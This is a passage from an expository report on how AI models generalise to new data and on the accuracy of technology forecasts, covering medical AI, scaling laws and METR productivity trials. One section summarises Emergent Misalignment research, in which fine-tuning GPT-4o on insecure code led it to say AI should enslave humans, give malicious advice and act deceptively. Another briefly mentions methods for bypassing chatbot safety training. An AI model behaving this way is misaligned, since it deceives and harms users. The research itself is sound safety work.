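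*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), the largest of these radiology reviews, compared the scores of 86 algorithms on internal and external data. On external data, 70 (81%) did worse, 42 (49%) lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10. By chance alone, about half would have done worse. A forecast of "slightly worse elsewhere" would therefore have been right far more often than "the same".

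None of the study features that Yu and colleagues examined was associated with the size of the drop in performance on external data. They could include only algorithms with published external tests, and developers who expect a bad result may not run such a test. They also advised caution about algorithms that did better on external data, because they suspected that leakage or unrepresentative test sets might explain some of those results.

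Internal validation may also overstate the accuracy of human readers. Radiology Business reported on an earlier review that found this overstatement for both health professionals and deep learning.

### Watson from quizzes to cancer

IBM tried to move a system from a television quiz to medicine, a much larger change than moving one between hospitals. In February 2011 its program Watson beat two champions of the American quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers and chose among them using weights learned from old quiz questions. IBM expected Watson's skill with ordinary language to carry over to medicine and promised the first health products within 18 to 24 months. It met that schedule, announcing a cancer product with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, in February 2013.

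Watson's skill at quiz questions carried over to medicine much less well than the schedule suggests. A quiz clue has one agreed answer that is usually written down somewhere, but the best treatment for a particular patient often isn't, and the relevant facts are scattered through abbreviated notes. Doctors at Sloan Kettering trained Watson for Oncology largely on invented patients, so its advice reflected one hospital's judgement, as PUFF's had. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it without using it on patients.

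In the best-known test of agreement, doctors in Bengaluru, India, compared Watson's advice on 638 breast cancers with that of their own panel of specialists. The two agreed in 93% of cases. That figure includes treatments Watson had listed only as "for consideration", and the panel had reviewed the cases where they differed a second time. Agreement also doesn't establish whether Watson or the panel was right, or whether patients did better.

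*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) called Watson's extension into medicine "a costly and potentially deadly failure". In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to an investment firm. IBM was right that a program good with language could be useful in medicine, as language models have since been, but it was wrong to expect this from the program that won the *Jeopardy!* quiz show.

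### The same test, made again

Researchers had for years compared image-recognition programs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested these programs on new photographs while trying to keep the task the same, whereas Watson's move had changed almost everything about its task. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and had paid workers check the labels, following the original procedure as closely as possible. The programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs.

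Builders do not seem to have fitted their programs to the old test by using it so often. If they had, the programs that gained most on the old photographs should have gained less on the new ones, but they didn't, and the order of the programs hardly changed. The new photographs were apparently a little harder. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the 11.7-point drop to random error in how the team behind the new test had estimated each photograph's difficulty, leaving about 3.6 points unexplained.

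Later models lose less accuracy on new images. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images rather than from ImageNet's own training set. CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet photographs, but on a new set of similar photographs CLIP scored 70.1% and the older network 64.3%. On sketches of the same objects the gap was much larger, at 60.2% against 25.2%. Their equal scores on the original test did not predict these gaps. Training on more varied material had made CLIP much better at handling changes it had not been specifically trained for, though it still lost six points on the similar photographs.

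### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but has nothing to do with the task. In hospital data, one of the easiest shortcuts is which hospital the data came from. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites a 2018 study in which John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from more than one hospital. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, and a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from.

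A program could score well above chance at detecting pneumonia by identifying the hospital an X-ray came from and ignoring the lungs. Suppose it is tested on 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 34% show pneumonia and 1,000 from one where 1% do, and it gives every image from the first hospital the same high score and every image from the second the same low score. If ties count as half, its AUC is 0.79 on the combined images but 0.5 within either hospital. A held-out test on the combined images would also give an AUC of about 0.79, because the held-out images contain the same shortcut.

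Developers often show doctors a heatmap of the areas that influenced a model's answer, partly in the hope that someone will notice when the model relies on the wrong thing. In tests by Chapagai and colleagues on X-rays that radiologists had marked, the brightest point of one network's heatmap fell inside the diseased area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the points that radiologists chose. They also tested whether the share of the heatmap's highlighting that fell on the chest helped to identify wrong answers. Adding this measure to the model's confidence did not meaningfully improve error detection at any of the three sites, and made it worse for one network in Hanoi. For now, checking a model's answers against correct labels is a better way to find this kind of failure than looking at heatmaps.

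Differences in labels, thresholds and patients account for much of the fall in scores, and a buyer can check each of these without knowing what the model has learned. Shortcuts probably don't explain most of the fall. They can't explain why the networks ranked patients in Hanoi so well, or why Epic's sepsis model did badly before doctors had ordered any tests.

### Commercial incentives

Thais argues that money also distorts claims about accuracy. Investors expect quick results, so developers gain by exaggerating how new and capable their work is and saying less about its reliability. Her clearest example is the Chinese company Baidu, which broke the rules of an ImageNet contest in 2015 to get a better score.

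There is no sign of anything like that at Epic. The company had the same reasons to overstate all its models, but its figure for the model that predicts deterioration on the ward held up almost exactly. Incentives better explain why years passed before outsiders tested a model used at hundreds of hospitals. Epic owned both the model and the records system it ran in. Singh, who asked people not to mock the company, argued in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) that this called for more scrutiny of its modelling.

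### Local retuning

Developers can reasonably reply to most of these results that nobody should expect a model to work at a new hospital without adjustment. Engineers calibrate other hospital equipment when they install it. On this view, an external test of an untuned model shows how it performs without the tuning that any careful customer would do first.

The second sepsis model supports the argument, since it met Epic's figures at four retuned sites. Retuning also changes what the developer is claiming. A developer who says a model has an AUC of 0.8 is forecasting how well it will work elsewhere, whereas one who says it will reach 0.8 after retuning is partly making a forecast about the customer's data and staff. Either claim can be honest, but a developer whose figure depends on retuning should say so alongside it. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first model in 2025,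 and any that had adopted it because of the published AUC had relied on a claim that Epic itself said depended on further work.

Cummings doubts that adding data can keep solving such problems. She describes engineers who respond to each failure by collecting more examples of it, and asks how much of this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" is practical or even possible. Her objection is strongest for rare situations on the road. The ways one hospital differs from others are mostly stable and common, so a few years of its ordinary records may well cover them.

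Builders can also reduce the need for retuning by training on more varied data from the start. In one study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, the external AUC of a program for finding multiple sclerosis lesions rose from 0.836 to 0.933 when its builders added artificially generated lesions to the training images. Another program, which classified bone tumours and drew on data from five hospitals, was 92.3% accurate in internal tests and 91.1% accurate in external ones.

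Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently at first, comparing its scores with patients' outcomes before anyone acts on the scores. Such testing costs money, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes that community hospitals, which lack the funding and technical staff of university hospitals, have few practical tools for it. Epic recommends retuning its second sepsis model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. A small hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need seven years of records, and the oldest might no longer reflect its current patients.

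## Predicting generalisation before the test

Before relying on a model, a hospital can test it without acting on its output, but most people decide whether to rely on a system before any such test, based on what they have seen it do elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers have also found formulas that predict a model's accuracy on new data, or the scores of models nobody has built yet. There is now enough evidence to compare the errors in people's judgements with those in the formulas' predictions.

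### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a language model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, which cover school and university subjects, law, business and logic puzzles. Each participant did 15 pairs of questions, and the survey collected 18,972 responses.

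For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimates. To avoid collecting thousands of these, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those. BERT did this fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the earlier answer was right. People's inferences are therefore regular enough for a program to learn. People also seem to react more to failure than to success. BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

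Inferences that follow a regular pattern can still be wrong. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation. People who saw this became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. The same inference would have been sensible about a person, since almost anyone who can answer the economics question can also do basic arithmetic.

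Such inferences can make a stronger model less useful than a weaker one, even when the stronger model is at least as good on every question. Suppose two models never make a mistake in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who decides that the second model is good at mathematics gives it all three subjects in equal amounts, and a third of the answers are wrong.

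Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing people's expectations with the models' answers. They gave wrong answers more weight for cautious users, who rely on a model only when very sure it will be right. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for a user who needs just 50% confidence but worst (0.379) for one who needs 99%, where the much weaker Alpaca scored best (0.392).

The second result is weaker than it sounds. At 99%, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly the average doubt people had about those questions. The scores imply that, on the questions each model got wrong, people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca about 61%. The researchers calculated these scores from 500 sampled pairs, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The score also adjusts for how many mistakes a model makes, so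 GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer. The survey did not name any model, so participants could not take GPT-4's reputation into account. The more reliable finding is that people expected each of the eight models to succeed on many questions it got wrong.

### Programmers who expected to be faster

The people in that survey saw one answer from an unnamed model. Programmers who use AI at work have far more evidence, but their forecasts were still inaccurate in a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use it for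 that task.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. The sample was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even 2% is far from the forecast. Outside experts, who had read a detailed description of the trial, were further off. Economists expected the time to fall by 39% and machine-learning researchers by 38%.

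After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, these programmers could have gone years without discovering their mistake.

Much of the earlier evidence for AI assistance came from easier work. In one experiment, programmers with AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, and they could see the tests it had to pass. In METR's trial, programmers worked on projects they already knew well, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. People who expected a similar gain there were generalising from a demonstration on easier work, and their forecast failed for much the same reason as Dostert's forecast about Russian.

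METR started a second experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR (2026) thinks both probably understate the time saved, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

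The original forecast of 24% was therefore wrong about the tools of early 2025 but may have been close for those available a year later. Self-reports remain unreliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents estimated that the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

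More recent measurements do show large gains. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people one of two models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot covered one task and had no group working without AI. METR also studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the data.

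### Experts predicting research results

Researchers have to guess which of their ideas will work before spending months on them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of guess using pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety training. The forecaster had to say which idea did better on most of the source paper's tests.

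Twenty-five researchers in language processing were divided into five groups, and each group judged pairs from a topic its members knew. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the rate expected from guessing. A language model trained for the task and aided by a program that searched for related papers got 29 right, or 64.4%. With only 45 pairs, luck can easily move a score by seven percentage points in either direction, so the experts may have been somewhat better than chance. Using only the best expert on each topic would have raised their score to 60%, but nobody could have picked those experts beforehand.

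The language model also needed training to do well. GPT-4.1 got about 52% of a larger set of 1,585 pairs right, and 77% after further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 older pairs. Wen and colleagues describe the first score as no better than guessing. This is a little harsh, because they asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted the model as wrong if its answers differed. A program that flipped a coin each time would have scored 25%, but one that always chose the idea with the longer name would have been consistent and might have scored 50%.

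The fine-tuned system's accuracy fell to 63.6% on a small sample of unpublished ideas, which could not have been in its training data. Medical models show the same kind of drop at new hospitals.

### A result that surprised researchers

Wen's experts knew which two outcomes were possible, but forecasting is harder when nobody has thought of the outcome. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not warn the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

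Before publishing, the group surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) quotes the social media thread in which Owain Evans, who led the work, announced the paper and described the survey. The researchers read a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, rated how surprising each would be, and found the real ones very surprising. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Evans called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. The researchers rated surprise rather than assigning probabilities, so their ratings can't produce a Brier score.

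When the paper came out, several people on social media said the result was obvious. Some of them may have expected it, but the survey is better evidence because hindsight could not have influenced the answers.

Researchers have since proposed explanations. In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) suggested that the training rewards malicious behaviour in code and does nothing to keep the model well behaved elsewhere. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, models appear to infer a malicious intention behind the examples and apply it in other contexts. A comparison in the original work supports this, since training on the same kind of insecure code did not make the model broadly malicious when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class.

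The effect was stronger in larger models, greater in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost absent in GPT-4o-mini. A careful developer who first tried the training on a small, cheap model would have concluded it was harmless.

Once researchers knew about the effect, they could predict some of its details. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it read test questions before the narrow training. These activations could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after the training. But someone first had to discover that questions unrelated to code were worth testing.

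### Accuracy on the line

Some formulas predict a model's accuracy on data from a new source without any theory of what the model has learned. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested thousands of image-recognition models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from a familiar source and on images from a new one. When they plotted the two figures against each other, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of sources.

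The line becomes straight only after a probit transform, which converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a single percentage point can mean halving the number of errors. The prediction is then:

probit(new accuracy) = slope × probit(familiar accuracy) + intercept

For example, CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later set that Recht and colleagues collected in the same way. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for this pair. An accuracy of 95% on CIFAR-10 has a probit of 1.645. The formula gives 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1.

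In Miller and colleagues' data, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models on these two sets. For satellite images taken several years after the training images, it accounted for 98.4%. Using more training data, training for longer or changing the model's size moved a model along the line but not off it.

But fitting the line requires labelled images from the new place and other models' scores on them. The formula is therefore useful for predicting how the next model will do where people have already tested several, and it gives no prediction for a hospital where nobody has tested any.

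#### Predicting without labels

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line from unlabelled images, which cost much less than labelled ones. They took pairs of neural networks and counted how often both gave the same answer, whether it was right or wrong. Two networks might agree on 90% of the familiar photographs and 81% of the new ones. Five networks form ten pairs, enough to fit a line through the agreement rates after the same transform. When accuracy followed a line, agreement usually followed almost the same line.

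For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. The table shows the predictions from both lines.

| Accuracy on familiar photographs | Predicted on new ones, using labels | Predicted without labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| 95% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| 99% | 95.9% | 96.3% |

The two predictions differ by less than one percentage point. Across the datasets where agreement followed a line, the method's average error was two points or less.

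It is not clear why this works. Two networks can agree because they make the same mistake, and the two lines match only for neural networks, not for older methods such as nearest neighbours. The networks also have to differ enough from each other, which is a problem when developers fine-tune them all from one large general-purpose model, because they may make similar mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the only reliable way to vary such models was to start each one's final layer from different random numbers. Combining models fine-tuned from different general-purpose models could also work.

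### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported cases that did not fit the line, and one closely resembles the problem a hospital faces when buying a model. Camelyon17 is a set of images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to say whether an image contains a tumour. Models that were about 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and accuracy at the familiar hospitals gave little indication of which models would do well at the new one.

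Agreement between the networks did not follow a line on Camelyon17 either, so a developer could have found out from unlabelled images that the prediction was unreliable. This is an advantage over human judgement, since the programmers in METR's trial had no such warning.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. In such cases, choosing the model with the best familiar score would mean rejecting the one that generalises best. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this inverse relationship. A model that memorises the wrong labels may do so by using the irrelevant features, which then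 cause errors on new data.

A line that fits the average can also hide failures in particular groups. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the models with the best accuracy on familiar data did worst. Sometimes these groups made up more than half of the new data. The examples in them had recognisable content in common, which suggests they were not just the awkward cases that any search across thousands of models will turn up. The researchers also separated out examples that were simply hard to classify, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*. A hospital whose patients mostly belong to one such group could get poor results from the model with the best average accuracy.

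Similarly, a language model's performance on one new test can be weak evidence of how it will do on the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other sets of sentence pairs. One model scored 86.0% on the first of these and 49.7%, about the level of chance, on another. After accounting for a model's accuracy on familiar data, they found that doing unusually well on one new set went with doing unusually well or unusually badly on the others, depending on the model. The largest models tested had about 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger ones may be more consistent.

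### Scaling laws

Scaling laws predict how much a model will improve as its developers make it larger and train it on more data. AI companies use these predictions to decide whether an expensive training run is worthwhile.

Developers predict a language model's loss better than any other quantity. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. For each piece, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next, and developers average this over all the pieces. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 2.58 to about 8%.

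In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to their losses:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of pieces of text in the training data. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two are power laws, which shrink by a fixed proportion each time *N* or *D* grows tenfold. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion pieces of text has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. The group's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces, has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

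Extrapolating further is riskier, because two formulas that give similar losses for existing models can give considerably different ones for much larger models. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the same data from a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their version gives 1.97 at Chinchilla's size, only 0.04 higher than the original, but puts the lowest possible loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69.

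OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes the best-known successful forecast. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

#### From loss to task scores

The loss does not directly measure what a customer cares about, such as whether the model can write a working program. Developers usually predict a test score in two steps. They first use the trend among smaller models to predict how much probability a larger model will give to the correct answers. They then use the scores of existing models to convert that probability into a percentage of correct answers. In 2024, Meta used this method to predict its largest Llama 3 model's score on a test of school science questions, and the prediction was only slightly too low.

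The second step can fail when a task is scored without partial credit. For example, a model that must get all ten steps of a task right will finish it 0.6% of the time if its accuracy per step is 60% (0.6¹⁰), 11% of the time at 80%, and 60% of the time at 95%. Small models may fail every attempt even as their accuracy per step steadily improves, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that many apparently sudden jumps in ability become smooth when the test gives partial credit.

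OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's scores on a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It first set aside the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by how well small models did on them. The predictions were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. This is a good record, but it excludes the problems small models could hardly solve, which are often the ones customers want to know about.

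Some trends also reverse. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Larger models did worse until GPT-4, which did very well, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction.

In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho collected published attempts to predict larger models' task scores from those of smaller models, and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental setup could change the trend completely. The formulas used for such predictions also apply to only one way of training. In 2024 OpenAI released models trained to reason at length before answering, which did far better at mathematics. A formula containing only model size and training data has no term for this change in training.

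Emergent misalignment also depended on model size, so in principle someone could have plotted it against size and looked for a trend. But scaling laws can predict only what people have thought to measure, and before 2025 hardly anyone had reason to ask a model trained on insecure code about its views on humanity.

### Comparing people and formulas

| Method | What it needs to know about the new domain | Typical mistake |
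|---|---|---|
| A person's judgement | Nothing, though knowledge of the domain should help | Assuming that a system finds the same things easy as a person does |
| Accuracy on the line | Other models' scores on labelled examples from it | Missing places or groups where the line does not hold |
| Agreement between networks | Unlabelled examples from it | As above, but a poor fit gives a warning |
| Scaling law | Smaller models' scores on the same task | Missing sudden jumps, reversals and new training methods |

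People can forecast results in any domain, even one they know almost nothing about. This is useful when there are no data, but a confident forecast may be based on very little knowledge. In METR's trial, the programmers, economists and machine-learning researchers all erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have cancelled out their errors. A formula's errors are usually small where its assumptions hold but can be very large where they don't.

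The predictions in the table are also easier to make, because the formulas predict a score on an existing test, often after dozens of other models have taken it. METR's programmers had to predict the effect of new tools on work that nobody had measured in this way. Nobody has compared the errors of people and formulas on the same set of new domains, so the evidence can't establish which would be more accurate on equal terms.

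People can also supply information that a formula lacks. A pathologist who knows that the new hospital uses a different stain can warn the developer before anyone collects an image. The developer can then check whether agreement between networks still follows a line on images from that hospital. Using both the formula and the pathologist makes more sense than choosing one, as long as someone records the pathologist's forecast so it can be scored later.

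A language model can read a description of a new experiment, as a person can, and be fitted to thousands of past results, as a formula can. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models fine-tuned on past results matched or beat the leading general-purpose models at predicting which research idea would do better.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how much such forecasts depend on knowing the domain, using more than 2,600 records of AI experiments from nine research settings. Language models ranked untried changes considerably more accurately when given lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting. These lessons could help more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning. When the forecasts guided which experiments to run, lessons from the same setting increased the best improvement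 found by 15.8%, and lessons from other settings by 11.6%. All nine settings involved developing language models, so the lessons would probably transfer less well to systems used in hospitals or on roads.

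## How accurate technology projections have been

The programmers in METR's trial were forecasting tasks they were about to start, which is easier than forecasting what a program will do in five or ten years. Several researchers have checked old collections of technology forecasts and counted how many came true. Their counts give a base rate, the share of similar forecasts that turned out right, which is a fairer standard for AI developers than perfection.

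### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that eight people with scientific backgrounds rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true down to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average grade was "Okay" or better.

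The panel gave some of its best grades to forecasts of "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Forecasts of human hibernation for months at a time and mining with nuclear explosives received some of the lowest. When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field.

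Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, though they also denied that the book was an attempt to predict the future. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant to express less confidence, but found evidence against this in a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies chances between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the first hundred more than 83%. If they gave every forecast a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Untrained people do better on general-knowledge quizzes, where they are right about 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

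### Methods and horizons

Albright's panel judged mainly whether something had happened by 2000. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also required it to happen close to the predicted date. They allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would therefore count as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

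The sample contained 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). About 38–39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years were right, compared with only 14% of longer-range ones. Of the nine features Fye and colleagues examined, only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on opinion. But the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods are best at predicting when. Dostert's forecast fits this pattern, since machine translation did arrive, but about half a century late.

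In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts for ten or more years ahead. They came from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to space travel. Mullins found that 152 of them (35%) were right. Of the technology forecasts alone, 37% were right, and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten.

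The same rule gave 14% for one set of long-range forecasts and 35% for another. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the second study, had chosen the reports partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the difference. The effect of the forecast horizon is still less certain than the first study suggests. The common claim that expert forecasts are no better than chance beyond five years comes from Philip Tetlock's research on political experts. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen less than he had assumed, and that few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published.

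Mullins's comparison of methods is also hard to interpret because it relies on so few documents. Forecasts that extended numerical trends were right 48% of the time and expert forecasts 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, and half of the correct trend forecasts came from one NASA report, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the methods rather than the people who used them.

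| Collection | Forecasts checked | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | An average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | The event happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, for ten or more years ahead | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for about 2020 | The technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

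### Why military forecasts scored higher

The last row comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected forecasts about land warfare from five sources, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast between 0 and 1, and the average score was 0.76.

Much of the gap between this figure and the others comes from the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had tested a complete prototype, put it on sale or used it experimentally. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 expected a robotic scout vehicle by 2020, and an army demonstrated one in 2008. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right, but it would be wrong under the 30% rule, because the vehicle arrived 12 years early and the rule allows an error of only 7.5 years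 on a 25-year forecast.

The choice of rule matters just as much for AI. Sergey Brin's five-year forecast for driverless cars would fail under the 30% rule, which would allow an error of 18 months, because rides without a driver came three years late. A marker who could give partial credit would probably have given some for the 2017 rides with a safety driver.

Kott and Perconti's assessors may also have scored the forecasts generously. They worked for the army that would use much of this technology, and they had to guess what some vague forecasts meant. But another long-range study that Kott and Perconti cite had a similar result. In 1981 its forecasters predicted which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen by 2011, and they were right about 13. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right only about once in 20 tries.

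Accuracy also varied by subject. Forecasts about sensing, communications and command averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. This resembles Albright's result for computers, which he attributed to trends already visible in 1967, as computing equipment steadily became more capable and cheaper.

Albright's 80% figure for computing is a reasonable base rate for an AI forecast only if the forecast rests on a trend like the falling cost of hardware, which Kahn and Wiener could extend. No such trend existed for the number of rules R1 lacked or for the everyday knowledge Cyc needed. The 80% figure fits forecasts of a language model's loss better, because the loss has followed a measured curve.

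Dostert, Simon, Minsky and the driverless-car companies did much worse than any of these base rates. At most two of their 15 dated forecasts described earlier came true on time: Brin's, if cars with a safety driver count, and Waymo's forecast of "up to" 20,000 cars, which almost any number would satisfy. But these forecasts are famous partly because they were bold, while the researchers who scored the larger collections included every checkable forecast they could find in their sources.

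These hit rates all exclude technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti considered this their study's most serious limitation, because failing to foresee a weapon may harm an army as much as waiting for one that never arrives.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

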